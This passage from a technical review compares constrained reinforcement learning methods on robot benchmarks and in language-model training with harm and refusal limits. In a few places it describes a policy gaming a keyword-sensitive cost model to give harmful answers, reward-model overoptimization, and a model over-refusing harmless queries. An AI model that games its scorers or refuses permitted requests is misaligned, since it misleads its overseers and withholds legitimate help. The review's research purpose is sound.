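| Hopper | 400 | 1980 (428.9) | 1683 (357.8) | 1713 (347.5) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2862 (4.8) | 2746 (22.3) | 2965 (16.8) | PID |
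| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4089 (283.8) | 2940 (315.4) | 3366 (387.0) | Fixed |

Changing the limit changed which method won on six of the eight tasks. The ordinary update won at both limits on Walker2d, and no method met the limit of 25 on Point Goal. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update is consistently best and that the choice of limit strongly affects the ranking.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If the three methods were equally good and chance picked each winner, the winner would still change between limits on two thirds of the tasks on average, or four to five of the seven that had a winner at both limits. Several margins are also small. On Hopper with a limit of 400, PID beat the ordinary update by 31 points of reward, while both standard deviations were above 140.

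The pattern is clearer in how often each method met its limit. With a limit of 10, the ordinary update met it on all four navigation tasks and PID on only one. With a limit of 25, the ordinary update met it on one task and PID on three. Testing only the usual limit of 25 would therefore make PID look safer, even though the ordinary update did better at 10. However, the ordinary update missed the limit of 25 only narrowly, with costs below 27 on all three tasks, whereas PID had a cost of 27.5 on Point Goal under a limit of 10.

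PID's tuning may explain that failure. According to the paper's formulas, each unit of excess cost adds 0.035 to the ordinary multiplier but only 0.0001 to PID's integral term. The fixed multiplier for this limit was 4.67, and the learned ones started at 1. At PID's rate, reaching 4.67 would take an average excess of about 21 over the 1,750 rounds of training. The cost was still 17 over the limit at the end, so training may have ended before the multiplier grew large enough. Spoor and colleagues used one PID setting throughout, with no derivative term, and say that a broader search would give more insight.

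They advise researchers to test several limits, some on steep parts of the frontier and some on flat parts, and they ask anyone who publishes a new benchmark to recommend suitable limits for it. Their list of recommended limits includes 20 and 150 for Point Circle, 15 and 40 for Point Goal, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. It does not include 25, the limit used in most of the single-cost experiments described so far.

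The length of training can also reverse a ranking. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports results under tight limits on three tasks where several agents control one robot. After 1 million interactions, the trust-region method MACPO met all three limits, while MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent PPO with multipliers, met two, with very low reward. After 10 million, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three and MACPO only one. Low cost early in training is weak evidence of safety. Under the usual limits, both methods had near-zero costs early on, which the paper attributes to robots that had not yet learned to move fast.

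### From one cost to several

With $N$ costs, the frontier has $N + 1$ dimensions, one for the reward and one for each cost. Its slope for each cost depends on all the other limits. Lowering a car's maximum speed may reduce the reward only slightly on its own, but combined with a tight limit on slow driving, it may leave no feasible policy.

Measuring such a frontier takes a lot of computation. For three costs, 25 values per multiplier make 15,625 combinations, or 156,250 runs per task with 10 seeds, compared with 250 runs for one cost. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues report, the three-cost runs would take about 3.6 million core-hours. Five values per multiplier would need 1,250 runs, which is more realistic but could miss sharp bends in the frontier.

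A task with one cost is the same as a task with several costs in which all the other limits are too loose to matter. So if the best multiplier update depends on the limit when there is one cost, it also depends on the limits when there are several, at least when all but one are that loose.

GradS, the vanilla sum, worst-constraint selection and the random-constraint baseline are identical when there is only one constraint, because each gives the only cost gradient a weight of 1. Spoor and colleagues' results therefore can't show how the four would rank under other limits. Their differences probably still depend on the limits. If every limit is loose enough, all the multipliers fall to zero, and all four strategies end up maximising only reward.

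### Meeting every limit at once

A designer with three constraints needs a policy that satisfies all of them, and success rates for each constraint separately don't show how often that happens. If each constraint holds in 90% of runs and the failures are independent, all three hold in 0.9³ = 73% of runs. With 16 such constraints, the figure is 19%.

Failures are rarely independent. If the constraints are redundant, the same runs tend to break all of them, and the share of runs that meet every limit can be as high as 90%. If the constraints conflict, different runs tend to break different limits, and with three constraints that share can fall to 70%. Researchers therefore have to count the runs that meet every limit.

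Averaging can also blur the result. Suppose three costs vary independently between runs, each spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 times its limit. Each cost averages exactly 1.0, so the policies look feasible on average. The largest of the three ratios, however, averages 1.1, and only one run in eight meets all the limits. For $N$ such costs, the average of the largest ratio is:

$$0.8 + 0.4 \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

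This is 1.07 for two costs and 1.18 for sixteen. The normalised worst cost can therefore rise as constraints are added, even if no single cost gets worse. A score slightly above 1 doesn't prove that any cost exceeded its limit on average. GradS scored between 1 and 1.06 in seven of its Circle settings. If Yao and colleagues took the maximum in each run before averaging, GradS may have met every limit on average in some of those settings.

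Taking the largest ratio of cost to limit in each episode would be stricter still. For example, a policy could have twice the allowed collisions and no speeding in half its episodes, and twice the allowed speeding and no collisions in the other half. Both costs would average to their limits, so the policy would be feasible, but its largest ratio would be 2 in every episode.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures joint safety directly, counting an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. The paper tests ten trained policies per method on 1,000 episodes each. It reports the share of safe episodes, along with the worst policy's safety rate and the largest single violation, both of which an average would hide.

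### Violations during training

The limits in a CMDP apply to the final policy. Suppose one method causes 200 unsafe events per episode for the first 100 episodes and 20 per episode for the next 900, while another causes 30 per episode for all 1,000. With a limit of 25 per episode, only the first method ends with a feasible policy, but it causes 38,000 unsafe events during training, compared with 30,000 for the second. Unsafe events do no physical harm in simulation, but on a real robot each one could do damage.

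*GUARD*, a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), reports the cost per episode at the end of training separately from the average cost over all of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also examines how far costs stray from the limit during training, and its results for two versions of PPO rank differently depending on the measure. PPO with a PID multiplier had fewer strongly unsafe episodes during training than PPO with an ordinary multiplier, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues conclude that PID improves safety. But in their table of results for 20 navigation tasks, the ordinary multiplier met the limit on 14 tasks and PID on 9.

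Spoor and colleagues' measure lies between the two. It covers the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million time steps, which is long enough for an oscillating method to meet the limit on average and still finish with an unsafe policy.

### Average cost and rare disasters

An expected-cost limit can't distinguish frequent minor violations from rare severe ones. Suppose one policy has a cost of 24 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 400 in the other 5%. The second has the lower average, 20, and both meet a limit of 25.

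Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, it is 24 for the first policy and 400 for the second. Kim and colleagues design SDAC to limit a related quantity, where $Z$ is the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ is the share of worst episodes that matters:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha} \, \mathrm{Std}[Z] \le d$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $\alpha = 1$, the second term vanishes and the limit applies to the average cost, as usual. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the formula adds 1.27 standard deviations to the average cost. A policy with an average cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 then scores 32.7, which exceeds a limit of 25.

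If costs follow a normal distribution, this quantity equals CVaR, but rare disasters don't fit that distribution. For the policy that has a cost of 400 in one episode out of 20, the formula gives about 200 at $\alpha = 0.05$, half the true value. That is still above a limit of 25, so the policy is correctly rejected.

Objective Suppression, by Zhou and colleagues, aims to keep the expected future cost within its limit after every state and action that the policy can reach, however rarely, rather than only on average. Suppose a car passes a school on 1% of its trips, with an expected cost of 500 from that point on, and has an expected cost of 5 on its other trips. Its average cost is about 10, which meets a limit of 25, but the policy fails the stricter requirement.

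Their algorithm only approximates this requirement. To make the problem tractable, they weight each state and action by how often the policy visits it, so rare situations again have less influence. They also report average collisions, collapses and lane departures, which don't show how often the car met the limit in the situations that motivated the method.

### Seeds, settings and code

Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds can give very different policies. In the benchmark paper *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 30.

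The next table shows why two or three are too few. If results follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the average:

| Runs | Half-width, in standard deviations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 3 | 2.5 | Zhou and colleagues, driving task |
| 5 | 1.2 | Yao and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.7 | Spoor and colleagues |
| 30 | 0.4 | *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* |

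Even ten runs may not be enough to tell whether a method is safe. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the winning fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. The interval around that average extends roughly 306 either way, well past the limit. Since costs can't be negative, a spread that wide also means some runs ended above 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

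*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of ordinary reinforcement learning, found that the choice of settings caused more variation than the seed. On continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms still depended on how many settings were tried, even after the best scores had almost stopped improving. Safe reinforcement learning adds more settings to tune, such as the initial value of the multiplier. Ji and colleagues set it to 0.001 for PPO, while Spoor and colleagues set it to 1. For PID, Ji and colleagues' integral setting is 100 times larger than Spoor and colleagues'.

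Equal tuning is hard to define because some methods have more settings than others. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* at least favored the baseline in tuning over its own method. It searched for settings only for the Lagrangian baseline and reran the best candidates with 30 seeds. According to the paper, poor tuning therefore did not cause the baseline's failures. A similar search for the vanilla sum would make the GradS comparison more convincing.

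Differences in code can affect results as much as a new method does. Ji and colleagues ran PPO with an ordinary multiplier on Point Goal and got a cost 50% above the limit. The same algorithm in an older library finished 23% below the limit and earned more reward.

### What Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD test

Shared benchmarks solve part of the problem by giving every method the same tasks and much of the same code. Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD define the CMDP with any number of costs, but their standard results use one total cost and one limit per task, as do CRAX's.

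| | Safety-Gymnasium | GUARD | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs with their own limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main cost limit | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Tuning | One set of values per algorithm | By hand for each method | A search for each method |
| Violations during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeds per result | Several | 2 | 10 |

The names of GUARD's tasks can suggest more constraints than there are. The eight obstacles in "Goal_Point_8Hazards", for example, all contribute to the same cost. Safety-Gymnasium's Safety Finger task also merges its constraints. It restricts three joints of a robotic finger and adds a cost of 1 at each time step when at least one joint is out of range. If each joint is out of range for 20 time steps, all at different times, the merged cost is 60, which exceeds a limit of 25 even though each joint would meet a separate limit of 25. Merging also hides any conflict between the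 joints, because the algorithm has only one cost gradient.

GUARD builds every method on TRPO with the same network, which isolates the effect of the safety method. Zhao and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods generally reduced costs the most but sometimes gave up a lot of reward. IPO, the logarithmic barrier method, did worst in that group. Both results may depend on the cost limit of zero. With that limit, an ordinary multiplier can never fall, and IPO's barrier is undefined for any policy with a positive cost. A limit of 25 could give a different order.

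GUARD also divides each method's cost by that of unconstrained TRPO. When Zhao and colleagues replaced static hazards with "ghosts" that chase the robot, most methods appeared to become safer by this measure, but TRPO's own cost had risen. If TRPO's cost doubles while another method's cost stays the same, that method's score halves without any change in its safety. Ji and colleagues compare code libraries by dividing average reward by average cost. At equal reward, a policy with a cost of 5 scores almost five times as high as one with a cost of 24, although both would rank equally in a CMDP with a limit of 25.

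In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods on eight tasks and, consistent with other evidence, found that none was best on every task. The methods included CRPO, P3O, and PPO with ordinary and PID multipliers. The researchers also varied the limits in a separate test.

### Conflict and feasibility

These benchmarks have only one cost per task, so they cannot test how a method handles conflict between constraints. Yao and colleagues had to build their own tasks around constraints they expected to be redundant or conflicting. These tasks are a sensible test of whether GradS works as intended, but they also favour it because it is designed to detect those relationships. The size of its advantage on ordinary tasks would depend on how often strong conflicts arise there, which researchers could find out by measuring the cosines during training.

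Some everyday conflicts are instead between the constraints and the reward. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid collisions and keep a distance from static objects, but sometimes can't do both and still make progress. A parked car satisfies both constraints, so the two costs need not conflict with each other. Comparing only the cost gradients would miss this kind of conflict.

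Benchmarks also rarely establish that their limits are achievable. If every method exceeds a limit, either the methods failed or no feasible policy exists. Spoor and colleagues' Point Goal results show that a limit of 25 is achievable on that task. All three methods exceeded it, but the ordinary update had an average cost of 9.1 when trained with a limit of 10. Its reward was much lower, at 6.6 instead of about 23.

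To test whether several limits can be met together, a researcher could first train a policy without the reward, only to lower the largest ratio of cost to limit. If every ratio falls to 1 or below, the limits are achievable together. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because training may have failed to find a policy that meets them all.

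## Do the findings carry over to training language models?

Developers often use policy gradients to make a language model helpful while limiting how often its answers are harmful, too long or badly formatted. This is a constrained problem like the car's, and researchers mostly handle it with learned multipliers. However, violations are often scored by another neural network, which can be wrong, and a popular training method normalises the signals in a way that can cancel a multiplier.

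### From driving to writing

The language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode is often a single answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between two answers and then scores new ones. A cost model can score harm in the same way. Training usually also penalises drift from the original model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's token probabilities and the original's.

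In language models, a limit on harmful answers can conflict with a limit on refusals, much like the car's upper and lower speed limits. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) tested a small model that reads images and text. Instructing it to decline harmful requests, without further training, cut harmful answers from 17.1% to 5.0% on a set of adversarial prompts, but the model then refused 25% of harmless queries.

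Reward and cost may conflict less in language model training than in robot tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained only for helpfulness also beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. A robot rewarded for moving fast usually doesn't become safer as a result.

As with the car, the limits apply to averages, so a model can stay within them even if all its harmful answers are to one kind of prompt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) partly addresses this for agents with different spending budgets. It gives each budget its own multiplier, so underspending at one budget can't offset overspending at another. Underspending on one task can still offset overspending on another task with the same budget.

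### Thresholds for two imperfect scores

A reward model only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied how pushing its score too high can make the answers worse. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used constraints to keep training from pushing the score that high.

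They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to continue everyday conversations. One training score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity. As each training score increased, this average first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point and used it as the threshold.

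The two scores are correlated, so Moskovitz and colleagues also fitted a surface to the evaluation results as a function of both scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate turning points, and thresholds set at this joint peak worked better. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. As with the car, a sensible limit for one cost depends on the others.

They compared five ways to use the scores, all based on PPO:

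| Method | Objective | Treatment of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum | Limit on drift only |
| PPO-SAT | Reach both thresholds | Fixed weights on squared distance from each threshold |
| µ-PPO | Minimise drift | Each score at or above its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum | Each score at or below its threshold, with a limit on drift |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise drift | Each score exactly at its threshold |

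The last three learn multipliers for the scores. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can be negative, because the method has to lower any score that passes its threshold. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO scored lower, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. ξ-PPO also held up better than PPO when the researchers trained both for three times as long.

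The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the fixed-weight methods got 10 tuning runs each, the same number used to find the thresholds. The constrained methods differ in what they constrain, but they all weight the constraints with learned multipliers. The results therefore support learned weights over fixed ones, but they don't show whether another way of combining the constraints would do better.

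### When the cost model is wrong

A simulator can count lane crossings exactly, but a cost model has to judge whether an answer is harmful. If its average is wrong, the multiplier enforces the wrong limit. Han writes $\varepsilon$ for the intended limit and $b$ for the amount by which the scorer overstates the true rate. If the multiplier settles at a value between zero and its cap, the true rate is:

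$$h = \varepsilon - b$$

One of Han's scorers, a 4-billion-parameter open model, overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. Meeting the 10% refusal limit would therefore have required a true rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier kept rising even though the model being trained refused only about 2% of harmless queries. The resulting pressure against refusing also weakened the limit on harm, so an error in one cost model created a conflict that didn't exist between the real constraints.

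A scorer can rank answers perfectly and still cause this problem. Han tested this with a different scorer by raising its probabilities to a power, which leaves their order unchanged. A power of 0.3 inflates a probability of 0.2 to 0.62, and a power of 3 deflates it to 0.008. With the inflated scores, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. With the deflated scores, the harm multiplier returned to zero, and 12.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the unaltered scores.

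Han corrects the scores with a function fitted to labelled answers from training. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to about one percentage point. The labels came from a larger language model, which also judged the final results. In a check of 200 answers against one human annotator, that model identified an estimated 72% of the harmful ones, so the corrected limit still differs somewhat from one based on human labels. The harm scorer's bias also changed as the policy learned, so a correction fitted only to the original model could become outdated.

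Some errors come from how the cost model learns. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise the cost model of Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a learned multiplier, for relying on comparisons between answers. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The model can then score a safe answer as unsafe because another answer is even safer. They also found that the model reacts to keywords. It scored a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". A policy could exploit this by avoiding such words while still giving harmful answers.

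*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains under a pessimistic limit and then tests the finished model. This guards against an unlucky sample of answers. But if the test uses the same cost model as training, it can't detect the cost model's mistakes.

### How group normalisation changes a multiplier

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, trains language models without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average. The simplest way to add constraints is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward first, as RCPO does:

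$$S_i = R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S}$$

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what this does to the weights. Let $Z$ be a signal after normalising it on its own, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviations of the reward and of cost $k$. With a weight of 1 on the reward:

$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S} Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k \sigma_k}{\sigma_S} Z_{k,i}$$

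The joint standard deviation $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, so raising one changes the weight of every signal. Suppose a model writes these four answers:

| Answer | Helpful | Harmful | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each signal has a standard deviation of 0.5, and no two are correlated. On a second prompt, all four answers are short enough and equally helpful, but two are harmful. The length multiplier stays at 1 while the harm multiplier rises from 1 to 3. The table gives the weights on helpfulness, harm and length, in that order.

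| Prompt | Harm multiplier | Normalised after merging | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 1, 1, 1 |
| First | 3 | 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | 1 | –, 1, – | –, 1, – |
| Second | 3 | –, 1, – | –, 3, – |

After merging, tripling the harm multiplier raises the weight on harm by only 57% on the first prompt and nearly halves the other two weights. On the second prompt it has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.01 would give the same update as one of 100. The division therefore breaks the usual equivalence between RCPO's penalised reward and the vanilla Lagrangian sum.

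Girgis and colleagues saw the effect in a small grid world where an agent had to avoid lava. With merged signals, a fixed lava weight of just 0.01 almost eliminated visits to lava. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

Separate normalisation also introduces a distortion. If 8 of 16 answers are harmful, each harmful answer is 1 standard deviation above the average cost. If only 1 of 16 is harmful, it is 3.9 standard deviations above. The same multiplier therefore penalises a rare violation almost four times as heavily as a common one. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, but argue that it makes training more stable.

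Leaving out the division preserves the multiplier's meaning, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) taught a model to call software tools using two rewards, one for correctness and one for format. Without the division, the model's correctness improved as much as it did with separate normalisation, but the model failed on format. Han got good results without the division in the experiments described below.

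### Three constraints on maths problems

Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve school maths problems in as few tokens as possible. They allowed at most 1% of answers to have the wrong format and at most 1% not to be a valid integer. The limit on wrong answers was 25% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10% for the 3-billion model and 5% for the 7-billion model.

They compared their method, which normalises each signal separately, with merged normalisation, PPO with learned multipliers, and GDPO. GDPO also normalises each signal separately but has no limits or learned multipliers. Each cell shows the share of test problems answered correctly, followed by the normalised worst cost, calculated here from the reported failure rates.

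| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, separate normalisation | 71.2%, 4.7 | 80.2%, 2.0 | 88.7%, 2.3 |
| Multipliers, merged normalisation | 64.0%, 6.6 | 75.1%, 3.5 | 73.1%, 5.4 |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4%, 11.4 | 64.2%, 24.1 | 89.1%, 2.2 |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 4.7 | 77.0%, 8.9 | 76.8%, 4.6 |

Separate normalisation beat merged normalisation at every size on both measures. It clearly beat PPO on the two smaller models and was about level with it on the largest. PPO's 3-billion-parameter model broke the format rule more than twice as often as its 1.5-billion-parameter model, possibly because the larger model's training run went wrong. Girgis and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs for this task.

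No method met all three limits on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that their models met the limits on the training problems, so compliance didn't fully carry over to new prompts. The 3-billion-parameter model, for instance, was allowed to get up to 10% of answers wrong but got 19.8% wrong on the test. Robot benchmarks often train and test in the same simulated environment, which can hide this gap.

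They also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write a car's planned path as text. The car had to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. With merged normalisation, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, yet the car stayed on the drivable area in only 88.7% of real test scenes. Separate normalisation raised this to 92.8%. PPO with multipliers got the best overall driving score on harder synthetic scenes, 0.536 against 0.516, so GRPO with separate normalisation is not always the better choice.

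In both experiments, the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to 1. A constraint whose limit can't be met could therefore take nearly all the weight, and Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints could stall.

### Limits on harm and refusal

Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless queries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,037 new adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs. The scores come from the open model that overstated refusals.

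| Treatment of the signals | No limits | Limits, original scores | Limits, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, then normalised | 8.9 | – | 10.2 |
| Normalised separately | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Not divided | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |

Correcting the scores didn't help when GRPO normalised the merged signal. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without limits. With the other two treatments, the corrected scores cut harm by about half, and the models refused about 4% of harmless test queries.

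Standard GRPO already met the 10% harm limit on these test prompts without any constraint. The limit had more effect in training, where Han used prompts that the original model sometimes answered harmfully. The experiment therefore shows that the repaired multipliers reduce harm, but not that they find the best model within the limit. It also provides little evidence about balancing two constraints, because the refusal multiplier stayed near zero after Han corrected the scores.

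Han also compared learned multipliers with fixed weights, using the second scorer. The learned harm multiplier peaked at 2 and settled at 1.42, and 7.6% of the model's answers were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, and one of 1.42 gave 12.0%. Han concludes that the final multiplier alone isn't enough to choose a good fixed weight. But this comparison used one run per setting, and repeating the learned version with other seeds gave 5.1% and 9.8%.

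### Which strategies have evidence from language models?

| Strategy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learned multipliers | Language models, with up to three constraints |
| Multipliers with added damping | Language models, with one cost |
| Fixed hinge penalties | Language models, with one cost |
| Weights based on gradients | Language models, with two objectives and no limits |
| Original CRPO, worst-constraint selection, GradS, gradient integration, logarithmic barriers | Simulated robots and other small simulated tasks |

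Learned multipliers have the broadest support. *CARGO-VL* (2026) also uses them to constrain three quantities, including unsafe answers and needless refusals. The choice of limit matters, as it does for robots. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) limited the average number of questions a coding model could ask per task. The model failed to meet limits of 0 and 0.25, and limits above 1 never affected training, so only a narrow range of limits tested the method.

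Multipliers can also oscillate in language model training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, replace the latest constraint signal $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ in the multiplier update. Summed over training, this gives the accumulated signal plus the current one, equivalent to the integral and proportional terms of a PID multiplier. On a 7-billion-parameter model with one safety constraint, this improved both reward and safety over the ordinary update. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary update unstable, so the advantage may shrink with better tuning.

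Pandit and colleagues use a fixed hinge penalty on harm, and human evaluators preferred their model to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons. They also changed the cost model, so the preference can't be attributed to the penalty alone. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a cleaner comparison, since its method differs from Safe RLHF mainly in penalising only violations. The method improved safety more than Safe RLHF did on two models, without making them less helpful.

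Some developers score each answer directly. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward with one score for safety and one for helpfulness. A model can earn reward for offering a safe alternative when a full answer would break the rules.

Evidence on comparing gradients is thinner. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses gradients to weight helpfulness and harmlessness on a 7-billion-parameter model, and reports a better balance than multiple-gradient descent. It treats both as objectives to improve and sets no limit on either. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) calls the behaviour of such multi-task methods in this kind of training "largely untested". Separate normalisation doesn't remove the need for these methods, because the combined signals can still interfere when they conflict, as *Don't Mix Rewards,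 Mix Policies* (2026) points out.

GradS would also need a lot of memory at this scale. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, so keeping separate gradients for the reward and three costs would take 56 GB. Training only a small set of added parameters, as Han does, would greatly reduce this. A direct test of GradS against separately normalised multipliers is therefore feasible, but would need at least two constraints that bind.
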